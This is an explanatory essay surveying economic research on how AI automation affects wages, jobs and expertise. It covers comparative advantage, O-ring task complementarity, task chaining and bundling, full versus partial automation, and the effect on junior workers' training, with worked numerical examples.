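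Tabarrok replies that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI, by contrast, might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists. When its abilities are this uneven, adding more AI increases how much each person can add to output, because a person who takes over one task frees AI for what it does best. Tabarrok admits that wages can still fall if the things people make get cheaper faster than people become more productive.

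Uneven abilities are not enough to protect workers' jobs, though. The tractor in the example is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at haulage, and the farmer still gets rid of the horse. Tabarrok's other points are stronger. Better technology and more investment can make people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the AI, and they may spend much of the income from it on things that other people make.

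Leontief himself saw a political difference between people and horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) wrote, "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," and added that they can also vote. He hoped they would vote for shorter working weeks and for policies to support family incomes. He thought a general wage cut would slow the adoption of machines but wouldn't protect jobs for long, because the machines would keep improving.

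### Competition for land and energy

Smith argues that horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and that both became more valuable in other uses. AI could put people in a position similar to the horses' by competing for resources they need.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, develops this into a direct reply to the argument from comparative advantage. Barnett accepts that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but he points out that this is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. His model treats AI workers as additional labour:

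Y = A × L^a × K^b × N^c, with a + b + c = 1.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital, and N is land or any other resource that investment can't increase. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of x while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by x^(−c).

The size of the effect depends on how much land matters. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage, and technology only has to become twice as productive to offset this. Barnett therefore thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives. He adds that wages could fall sooner if the number of AI workers grows much faster than the factories, railways and other capital they need, but notes that AI could also speed up construction and research.

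Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technological progress must eventually run out. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding more AI workers drives wages down. Without AI, wages would stop falling near the level that keeps workers alive, because the population would shrink. AI workers may need much less energy than people, so in his model wages can fall further. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

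Those probabilities are hard to derive from the model. We can infer little about the next hundred years from a limit that applies over 30,000, so the forecast depends mostly on Barnett's judgement of how soon progress will slow down. In the model, AI is also a perfect substitute for people, an assumption Tabarrok rejects.

The economist Joshua Gans is more optimistic about how technology affects wages. In *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (2025), he criticises the assumption that AI benefits only its owners, which he calls the "Lump of AI" fallacy. He finds that in a simple economy with one good, better technology raises real wages unless it makes capital so scarce that interest rates rise sharply, which is much the same as Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run result. But the one good also serves as the capital, so this economy has no land that could become scarce.

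People might also protect their wages by ignoring AI and continuing to produce for one another. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss this possibility in their podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell objects that people would still need raw materials, and that a powerful AI might already have used up the wood they need to make a knife handle. He nevertheless gives a 70% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

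Newman asked Smith why anyone who cared only about output would spend resources on feeding and housing workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that a cap on the electricity going to data centres would be enough to prevent this shift of resources away from workers. They eventually agreed that people will be all right if there is a natural limit on AI, or if governments either impose a limit or share out the wealth. Smith added that people would also keep their value if some skills remained unique to them.

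Newman doesn't expect a natural limit, and in the comments on his blog, Second Thoughts, he notes that a legal limit changes the argument. If people can afford food only because the law reserves energy for them, then policy, not comparative advantage, protects them.

### When low pay becomes unemployment

Employing a lawyer costs more than the wage, because someone has to recruit the lawyer, explain the work and correct mistakes. If this costs $5 a day, the most the lawyer can earn falls from $100 to $95 when compute is expensive. When compute is cheap, it falls from $2 to minus $3, so the firm wouldn't hire the lawyer even for free.

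A commenter on Noahpinion expects this to be the normal case. Handing a task to AI would be like zipping up your own trousers, where arranging for someone else to do it would be far more trouble. One of Smith's defenders on Second Thoughts replies that AI will be extremely expensive to divert from work such as developing fusion power and curing diseases. They disagree about v, the value of the last unit of compute. If v is very high, the cost of managing a person hardly matters, but if it is only a few dollars, whether the person has a job depends on that cost.

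Cheap compute and expensive land therefore first lower what people earn and raise what they have to spend. Either effect can then cause unemployment. A minimum wage rules out any job worth less than that to the employer, and someone with no other income can't take a job that doesn't cover food and rent. Fixed costs of employment, however, can eliminate a job even if the worker would do it for nothing.

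### Gains from trade, but not a living wage

Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade between people and the owners of AI, as long as dealing with each other costs less than the extra output is worth. They produce more together than they would apart, and there is a price at which both sides are better off than if they didn't trade. People may still earn less than they did before AI. Some individuals may also not gain from the trade. For example, clients who switch from lawyers to AI benefit, but the lawyers may not.

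Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they all have a comparative advantage in something. Low wages need not mean poverty if people have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn money from investments. That income depends on who owns what, which comparative advantage does not determine.

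Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee work in one's own profession either. Suppose the lawyer could make two home-care visits a day, and a robot would need 0.2 units of compute for each. The two visits would free 0.4 units, four times as much as a memo does. With compute at $1,000 a unit, the lawyer could earn up to $400 a day as a carer but only $100 as a lawyer. Computers have long been better at difficult arithmetic than at moving around a room. If that pattern continues, comparative advantage favours electricians over lawyers, and a law degree may add nothing to its holder's earnings.

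The best choice of career could also change faster than people can retrain. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine, and that ten years later other uses of compute become so valuable that human doctors are needed again, but medical schools have declined by then.

Comparative advantage can also divide the tasks within a single profession between AI and people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists, who may no longer read chest X-rays once AI does it, but would still talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Whether radiologists end up better or worse off depends on how the value of their remaining tasks changes when reading an X-ray costs almost nothing.

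## Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would be good news. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could put more care into strategy, and clients might buy more legal services because they are better and cheaper. Alternatively, there might be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it.

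The case for optimism is that the tasks in a skilled job depend on one another. A brilliant negotiating strategy is worth little if the contract contains a serious mistake. When a machine takes over some of the work, how well people do the rest may therefore matter more.

### One weak link

The economist Michael Kremer put this idea into a model in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If production takes n tasks with qualities q₁ to qₙ, output is their product:

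Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that small differences in skill compound when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a device takes ten steps to make and works only if every step goes right. If each step goes right 99% of the time, about 90% of the devices work. If each step goes right 95% of the time, only about 60% do.

Because the steps' success rates multiply, doing one task better is also worth more when the others go well. Raising one step from 95% to 99% adds four percentage points to the share of working devices if the other nine steps are perfect, but only 2.5 points if each of them is at 95%.

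Kremer's model multiplies together the work of different people in a firm. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) does the same, but extends the model to workers with two tasks each. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead multiply together the tasks within one person's job and ask what happens when a machine takes over some of them.

### What the worker does with the freed time

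In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. A machine does any task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k, and output becomes

Y = θ^k × [a × h / (n − k)]^(n − k).

Suppose a lawyer has three tasks: reviewing documents, planning strategy and negotiating. The quality of each task is three times the share of the day spent on it. If the lawyer spends a third of the day on each task, every quality is 1, and output, the product of the three qualities, is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

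Now a machine reviews the documents at a quality of 0.8, worse than the lawyer managed. The lawyer spends half the day on each of the other two tasks, so the quality of each rises to 1.5, and output is 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8. If a machine plans the strategy too, the lawyer negotiates all day at a quality of 3, and output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. But if machines do all three tasks, output falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, about half of what the lawyer produced alone.

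If we ignore costs, the lawyer keeps the last task, negotiation, until machine quality reaches 3. The machine has to match a lawyer who only negotiates, which is a much higher standard than when the lawyer was doing all three tasks.

The size of this benefit depends on assuming that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, automating one task raises output to 1.2 instead of 1.8, automating two gives 1.11, and a machine can take over the last task once the machine's quality reaches 1.73. The benefit of focus is probably large for a lawyer who is always short of time to think and small for one who already has enough.

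Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that a firm can't evaluate tasks for automation one at a time, because automating one changes the return to automating the others.

They also conclude that firms may adopt machines in batches, even if the technology improves smoothly. Suppose each machine costs 2.8 units of output and works at a quality of 1.5. Automating one of the lawyer's tasks leaves the firm with 0.575 units after it pays for the machine, less than the original output of 1. Automating two leaves it with 1.15, so the firm buys either two machines or none.

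Their third conclusion is that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it increases the value of the tasks people still do. If the machines doing the lawyer's other two tasks improve from 0.8 to 1, output rises from 1.92 to 3 although the lawyer works as before. Whether the lawyer receives any of the gain depends on the labour market. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) estimate how workers' skills vary from task to task and project that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

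### Why adding up exposed tasks can mislead

An exposure score measures the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, so if AI can do one of a lawyer's three tasks, a third of the job is exposed. Gans and Goldfarb argue that predicting the loss of a third of lawyers from this score overstates displacement when the tasks are complements, because it leaves out the improvement in the remaining work.

This is right if lawyers use the gain to do better work for the same number of clients. But if clients want a fixed amount of output and each lawyer now produces 1.8 times as much, the profession needs 44% fewer lawyers, which is more than a third. So adding up tasks gives the wrong answer, which may be too low or too high.

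The tasks in a job are not always complements, either. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know which tasks its workers prefer, though the workers do. When this lack of information causes few problems, automating one task makes the others cheaper to get done and reduces the surplus that workers generate. Tasks can become complements only when the lack of information is a large problem.

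### Why AI may take a step it does badly

In the O-ring example, the lawyer keeps a task as long as a focused person does it better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a worker may lose a task even then, because the order of the work also matters.

They divide production into a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with the worker checking only the final output, which the researchers call a chain. If the check reveals a failure, the AI starts again. With success probabilities q₁ to qₘ for the steps in a chain, the expected human time is

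(time to check the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ).

The table uses numbers from their paper, with minutes as the unit and an analyst's work as an illustration.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choosing a method | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Drafting the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

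If the firm judged each step separately, it would leave the cleaning and the choice of method to the analyst and give AI the summary. This takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps, each attempt succeeds 26% of the time and takes the analyst four minutes to check, so the expected time is 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the choice of method, even though AI usually fails at it, because giving that step to the analyst would break the chain and the analyst would have to spend 25 minutes cleaning the data.

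The calculation assumes that four minutes is enough to spot a bad method from the summary alone. The chain would still be better than the step-by-step arrangement as long as the check took no more than about nine minutes. In law or medicine, though, a polished document can hide an early mistake, and finding it may require repeating much of the work.

The order of steps can also protect workers. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest way to do the work uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the time falls to 24.2, even though the amount of exposed work is the same.

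Better AI may therefore change little for a while and then a lot. In another of their examples, the firm uses AI for only one step as the AI's quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Just above 0.92, the firm also uses AI for a second, much harder step.

To test the theory, the researchers combined the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues with records of how people used Claude. The US occupational catalogue does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded.

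AI use did cluster. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in occupations and 1.16 in business processes, longer in both cases than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after, a sizeable difference given that AI did only about 13% of tasks overall. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the type of occupation or work.

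The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. The researchers found no clear effect of scattering in occupations, where they had to infer the order of tasks. All of these results are associations, so they don't show that a task's position caused AI to take it over. Long chains were also rare, but the usage records come from a study published in 2025, and the model predicts longer chains as AI improves.

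### What holds a job together

Over a longer period, firms can change which tasks make up each job as well as automate tasks. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, even when the worker is using only one of them. For example, a university pays a professor the full rate for wiping the board. Hiring someone cheaper to do it would interrupt the lecture, and arranging this would take longer than wiping the board.

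Firms therefore split a job when the saving in wages exceeds the cost of handing work from one person to another. AI lowers both the saving and the cost, so Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies a similar trade-off, in which each person who receives work has to work out what was done before. He finds that a senior job can survive automation while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears.

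Suppose a law partner costs £240 an hour and a junior lawyer £60. A memo takes the junior two hours, and the partner spends 15 minutes explaining the case and checking the result, so the memo costs £180. The partner could write it alone in an hour and a half, but that would cost £360. Now suppose AI can draft memos. The partner already knows the case and needs only 20 minutes to instruct the AI and check the draft, which costs £80. The junior could use the same AI and finish in half an hour, but would still need the partner's 15 minutes, so the memo would cost £90. The partner therefore stops delegating, even though the junior costs a quarter as much per hour. Since partners usually start out as juniors, the profession would then need another way to train future partners.

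The jobs that survive may also change. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could have radiologists both advise other doctors and supervise the AI, or give the supervision to a separate specialist. This choice matters to a radiologist who is good at only one of these tasks.

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. In a weak bundle, AI can take over a task and leave a person with a narrower job, which reduces employment unless lower prices raise demand for the product enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reassigned independently, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing them. This protects both the job and the worker's share of the revenue.

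A summary of a Princeton talk lists several factors that can keep tasks bundled in one job: the need to coordinate actions, knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and results that an employer can measure only jointly. It gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle.

Knowledge that carries over from one task to another may also explain why automating part of a job sometimes saves little time. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) describes a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. Debugging is easier for the person who wrote the code. Suppose each half takes four hours, but debugging code written by AI takes seven. Automating the writing saves one hour out of eight, and automating the debugging as well saves the other seven. *Workflows and Automation* concludes more generally that automating the first few tasks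 in a closely related cluster may hardly raise output, and that automating the rest raises it more.

### When a machine can do the last step

Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, a blog post about Gans and Goldfarb's paper, concludes that labour's share of income "is unlikely to collapse". But workers are protected in the paper's model because people still do at least one task better than machines. The main objection to the complementarity argument is that workers lose this protection when no such task is left.

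Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a complex task with two essential steps:

T = [π × T₁^ε + (1 − π) × T₂^ε]^(1/ε), with ε < 0.

T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of each step, and π is the weight of the first. The elasticity of substitution between the steps, σ = 1/(1 − ε), is below 1, so a large amount of one step can't make up for a lack of the other. But people and machines can replace each other within each step.

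In a simple numerical example, the two steps have equal weight and σ is 0.5. A worker can do one unit of either step. Machine capacity is the number of units of the first step that machines could do per worker. Machines either cannot do the second step or are 100 times less productive at it than at the first.

| Machine capacity | Output, second step always human | Wage | Labour share | Output, both steps automatable | Wage | Labour share |
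|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 91% | 1.8 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 99% | 3.3 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 99.9% | 18.2 | 1.65 | 9% |

Machines initially replace people in the first step, and the labour share falls by half. Once machines do all of that step, everyone works on the second step, which becomes the bottleneck. Adding machines then makes workers more valuable, so the wage more than triples and the labour share rises to 91%.

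If machines can never do the second step, wages and workers' share of income keep rising, but output can't exceed 2. If machines can do the second step, firms start using them there when capacity passes 10. People and machines are then substitutes again, and workers' share of income falls towards zero while output grows without limit. After the first step is automated, workers' share is therefore highest just before firms start using machines in the second.

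In this example the wage stops rising but doesn't fall. It would fall if machines learned the second step only after they became abundant. At a capacity of 1,000, the wage drops from 2.00 to 1.65 if machines are as poor at the second step as the table assumes. If they are as good at the second step as at the first, the wage drops to 0.50, which is what people earned before there were machines. In Growiec's more general version, where people and machines are imperfect substitutes within each step, wages continue to rise after full automation, but more slowly than output.

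Growiec also concludes that full automation leads to technological unemployment, while partial automation raises employment. But the household in his model receives all the income from the machines and chooses to work less because it can live well without working. This is closer to early retirement than to being laid off, and a lawyer who owns no machines would not have that choice.

He illustrates the shift by comparing Kodak, which employed about 145,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of 15 founded in 2010. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since Kodak made film and cameras while Instagram relied on phones that other companies made. He also describes Amazon as selling books without any human input, although a great many people work in its warehouses and deliver its orders.

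### Why the job can look safest just before the end

The lawyer with three tasks faces a similar reversal. Suppose machines already do two of the tasks, a firm has a fixed number of such jobs, and the machines cost nothing to run. At a machine quality of 2, each job produces 12 with the lawyer and 8 without, so the firm would pay the lawyer up to 4. At a quality of 2.5, the job produces 18.75 with the lawyer and 15.6 without, so the most the firm would pay falls to 3.1, and at 2.9 it falls to 0.8.

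Output per lawyer rises throughout, reaching 27 at a quality of 3. But the most the firm would pay the lawyer peaks at a quality of 2 and then falls to zero, so higher productivity doesn't always make the lawyer more valuable to the firm. Gans similarly argues that once full automation becomes credible, the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

The firm may also dismiss the lawyer before machine quality reaches 3. At a quality of 2.5, replacing the lawyer reduces output by 3.1, but the firm still gains if the lawyer's pay is higher than that.

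Imas argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last task of a job, because they save the whole wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million, and a firm pays 100 workers $100,000 a year each. If the task is the only one left, the firm recovers its money in a year. If the task is one of 20 equal tasks, automating it frees time worth $500,000 a year, and the firm needs 20 years to recover its money. One reader of Imas's post concludes that firms might put off investing in automating jobs with many tasks until outside progress has left only one task to automate, and then replace the workers suddenly.

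For the same reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who combine research, analysis, presentations and client relationships. This is almost the opposite of what exposure scores for language models suggest.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how the number of tasks in a job affects the chance that machines can do all of it. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn independently from all tasks, machines can do the whole job with probability β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, this probability is 0.1% when machines can do half of all tasks, 35% when they can do 90%, and 90% when they can do 99%. Most jobs of this kind therefore survive until machines can do nearly all tasks, and then disappear quickly.

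The tasks in a real job are not independent. An AI that can do nine of a lawyer's tasks has a better-than-average chance of doing the tenth, so whole jobs may become automatable earlier than the formula implies.

### How defenders can reply

The simplest reply is that the last step may never be worth automating. Li and colleagues argue that gaining the last few points of accuracy will often cost more than the labour it saves, although their argument is weaker when many firms share a system.

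Full automation could also take a very long time. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), AI improves by accumulating data, and the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law even when the economy eventually automates everything. In the simplest power law, a share that is 10% after ten years is still 5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. When machines can do 95% of all tasks, 40% of jobs with ten core tasks would still need a person, by the formula for independent tasks. But with capital accumulation, the model also produces explosive growth and stagnant long-run wages, so people would keep working for a long time without sharing in most of the gains.

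Another reply is that perhaps nobody can list all the tasks in a job. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who observed that employment in radiology was growing even though he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suspects that the task model seems plausible mainly for other people's jobs, because we don't see everything they involve. If a job includes essential tasks that nobody has written down, an AI that can do every listed task may still fail at the job. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a profession is about to disappear, but a weaker reason to expect it to last. AI may learn the unlisted tasks too, and rules or rising demand for scans could also explain the growth in radiology.

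New tasks could also keep people employed. Growiec acknowledges that his model leaves them out, and that people might move from one new task to the next as machines take over each one. But he notes that Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect requires new tasks that machines can't do at first. If machines can do new tasks as soon as they appear, creating more of them doesn't restore demand for labour.

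Growiec also cautions that his model assumes everyone can do the step that machines can't. In reality, that step may require skills that some people can't supply at any wage, and then technological unemployment can arise before automation is complete. The lawyer in the example moved from reviewing documents to negotiating and did it well, but a lawyer whose strength was reviewing documents might negotiate poorly.

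## Whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job

The lawyer who handed document review to a machine could earn a living by negotiating partly because few people negotiate well. If the machine had taken over negotiation instead, document review would have become the essential human task, but many more people could have done it. Complementarity raises the value of the work that people keep, but it raises the pay of those already doing that work only if others can't easily join them.

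*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two US occupations that computers transformed. Around 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks inspected stock and computed prices. Both did many routine tasks, so a forecast based on exposure to automation would have predicted similar outcomes for both. Instead, pay moved in opposite directions in the two occupations, and so did employment.

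| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 (adjusted for inflation) | Hourly pay, 2018 (adjusted for inflation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software automated filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with problems that require specialised knowledge. Scanners and stock-control systems automated tracking and pricing, the tasks that had required the most training, and left inventory clerks to count and shelve goods. Autor and Thompson argue that automation narrowed the pool of people qualified for the accounting job and widened it for the inventory job.

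### How a job opens to newcomers

Their model ranks workers and tasks on one scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker can do any task up to their own level and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks that anyone can do with expert tasks up to a maximum level, φ. Everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't, so nobody below φ can enter while the hardest task still needs a person. Machines do every expert task up to a level I, which rises over time. Their share of the occupation's tasks is

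min(φ, I) / [b(1 − φ) + φ],

where b(1 − φ) is the amount of work that anyone can do.

If b is 1.5, as in the paper's illustration, half the tasks in an occupation with φ = 0.6 require expertise and anyone can do the other half. When machines reach level 0.3, they do a quarter of the work. The occupation's workers spend more time on the rest and earn more, and 60% of the workforce still can't compete with them. When machines reach 0.6, they do half the work, and none of the remaining tasks require expertise. Newcomers enter, employment jumps, and pay drops to the level of unskilled work. The job still exists, but the experts have lost their advantage to other people, whereas the lawyer in the O-ring example eventually lost the last task to a machine.

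The model explains the inventory clerks better than the accounting clerks. When machines take over an occupation's easier tasks, its hardest task stays the same, so the same people qualify as before. In the model, employment then falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to more workers. Something else must explain the loss of half a million accounting clerks' jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the clerks may have become so productive that customers needed fewer of them, but they exclude this from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices.

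### What four decades of job descriptions show

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using vocabulary to measure expertise so that the results didn't depend on their own opinion of each task. Specialists develop specialised words, so they counted a task as more expert if the words describing it are rare in general reading and associated with a particular subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color".

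One flaw in the method is that it scores senior managers too low, because official descriptions of their work use phrases such as "prepare plans". Still, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. After allowing for education and broad type of occupation, the differences were about 7% and 13%.

The researchers then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to recognise the same task when it was worded differently. File clerks, for instance, no longer punch data onto cards. That task scored far lower for expertise than the rest of their work, so losing it raised the job's average.

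In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on AI, Autor and Thompson report that when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18% and its employment fell. When requirements fell, pay fell in proportion and employment rose. Separately, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them. A job that loses its expert tasks to AI therefore becomes easier to enter, but there may also be less work in it.

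These correlations could reflect other changes over the same four decades. For a stronger test, the researchers predicted each occupation's change in expertise by assuming that computers had removed all the routine tasks it contained in 1977. Pay fell where the routine tasks had been the expert part of the job and rose where they had been the supporting part. Because the prediction uses only 1977 job content, later changes in pay can't have caused it, but some other force could still have affected the same occupations.

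The inventory clerks are probably an example. Their pay fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. If lower pay alone explained the increase, employers would have had to hire about 7% more clerks for every 1% fall in pay, which seems improbable. The growth of online retail and its warehouses must have created many of these jobs.

### When AI affects only a few tasks

Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that firms' demand for labour falls as the average exposure of a job's tasks to AI rises. But they also found that, for a given average, exposure concentrated in a few tasks can raise demand. Autor and Thompson explain that workers can then move their effort to the less exposed tasks.

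Suppose two analysts each earn £40 an hour and divide their time equally among five tasks. For the first analyst, AI lowers the value of an hour's work on every task by 20%, so she earns £32 an hour whatever she does. For the second, AI makes human work on one task worthless and leaves the other four unaffected. The average loss across the five tasks is again 20%, but he can spend all his time on the other four and still earn £40 an hour if his employer needs more of them. He may earn more if, as in the O-ring model, the extra attention improves the whole product.

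Workers whose exposure to AI is concentrated in a few tasks aren't guaranteed good pay, however. If AI only reads scans, a radiologist can spend the freed time advising other doctors. Whether that work still pays a radiologist's salary depends on who else could do it. If a less specialised doctor could give the same advice using the AI's report, radiologists might keep plenty of work but lose the extra pay they earn for their years of training.

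The same tool can also affect senior and junior staff differently. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding may be a supporting task for a senior software engineer but the main expertise of a junior one. AI that writes basic code could then raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior's.

### Who gains when more people can do expert work

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) sees an opportunity in AI's ability to open professional work to more people. He observes that expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the typical controller earned $132,250 and the typical guard $33,380, because far fewer people can do the controller's job.

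As computers took over routine work, professionals gained and much of the middle class lost. Autor argues that AI could reverse this trend because it can learn from examples how to make judgements that nobody can write down as rules. With its help, people with some relevant training could do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Autor says this is attainable but does not forecast that it will happen.

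Suppose 100 lawyers handle house purchases at £80 an hour. AI then allows paralegals, who earn £25 an hour elsewhere, to do the same work equally well. Eighty of them join, which raises employment in this work by 80%, and pay falls to £40 an hour. The paralegals each gain £15 an hour, or £1,200 in total, while the lawyers each lose £40, or £4,000 in total, unless they find better-paid work. If the whole saving reaches clients, they pay £4,000 less for the amount of work they bought before, and they buy more.

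Society gains overall in this example, with the benefits going to clients and to people who earned less than the lawyers. But the lawyers do poorly, which job numbers alone would not show. In Autor and Thompson's model, too, automation always raises total output but leaves someone worse off.

New kinds of expertise may appear, but Autor and Thompson warn that they typically benefit different people from those whose work is automated. Few factory workers who lost their jobs to machines became programmers, and radiologists whose diagnostic skills AI surpasses probably won't become AI researchers.

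Autor's hope also depends on AI becoming good enough for a paralegal to do a lawyer's work, but not so good that clients need neither of them. If anyone could do the work without training, the paralegals would lose their new premium too. Autor argued in 2024 that tools generally extend expertise rather than replace it. In the later essay with Thompson, he also considers a future in which machines leave human expertise with no economic value.

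### Designing AI to raise the value of skill

The effect on expertise may depend partly on what developers choose to build. Acemoglu, Autor and the economist Simon Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do (*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, February 2026, summarised on the blog Conversable Economist). Their examples include tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants.

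They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases, because a system that works alone has to be nearly flawless. An assistant can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as an expert is there to catch them.

This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. A system that is wrong once in ten cases needs an expert to check it, but one that is wrong once in 10,000 may not. The definition also hides a conflict between workers. A tool that lets an electrician's assistant diagnose faults makes the assistant's skills more valuable, but it also makes the electrician's skills less scarce.

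Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson worry that firms' incentives and habits favour replacing workers. For example, the US tax code treats investment in machinery more generously than investment in training. They want governments to change such incentives and cite the spread of electronic health records as a precedent. A 2009 law paid US hospitals to adopt these records and penalised those that didn't, and the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade.

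The precedent shows that governments can speed up the adoption of a technology. Steering how firms use AI is harder, because a firm can use the same model to help a lawyer draft a contract or to draft it without a lawyer. Equal tax treatment for training and machinery avoids this problem because officials don't have to decide which tools are pro-worker.

### Where later experts come from

Firms may also automate too much entry-level work. When the law partner in the earlier example stopped delegating memos, the junior lost a chance to learn how a partner approaches a case. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which many junior workers lose such chances.

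In the model, people start as novices and become experts. Novices do routine tasks for experts and absorb their tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that nobody can fully write down. A novice later becomes as skilled as the best expert they worked with, unless they have a better idea of their own. Automating the routine tasks raises output immediately, but novices then work with fewer experts, so good practice spreads more slowly.

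Ide derives a formula for the resulting fall in the long-run growth rate of output per head, in percentage points a year:

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/d))^(d/T)].

Here a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. Ide sets g, the growth rate without the additional automation, at 2%. The share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, x, is 65%. The measure of how widely experts differ in skill, d, is 0.5, and the length of each career stage, T, is 20 years.

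Annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points if AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if it takes over 30%. Ide combines these losses with two forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity. In the 30% case, output is about 7% higher after ten years than without the automation, but almost 20% lower after a century. Output per head would still be nearly six times today's level by then, because most of the 2% annual growth continues.

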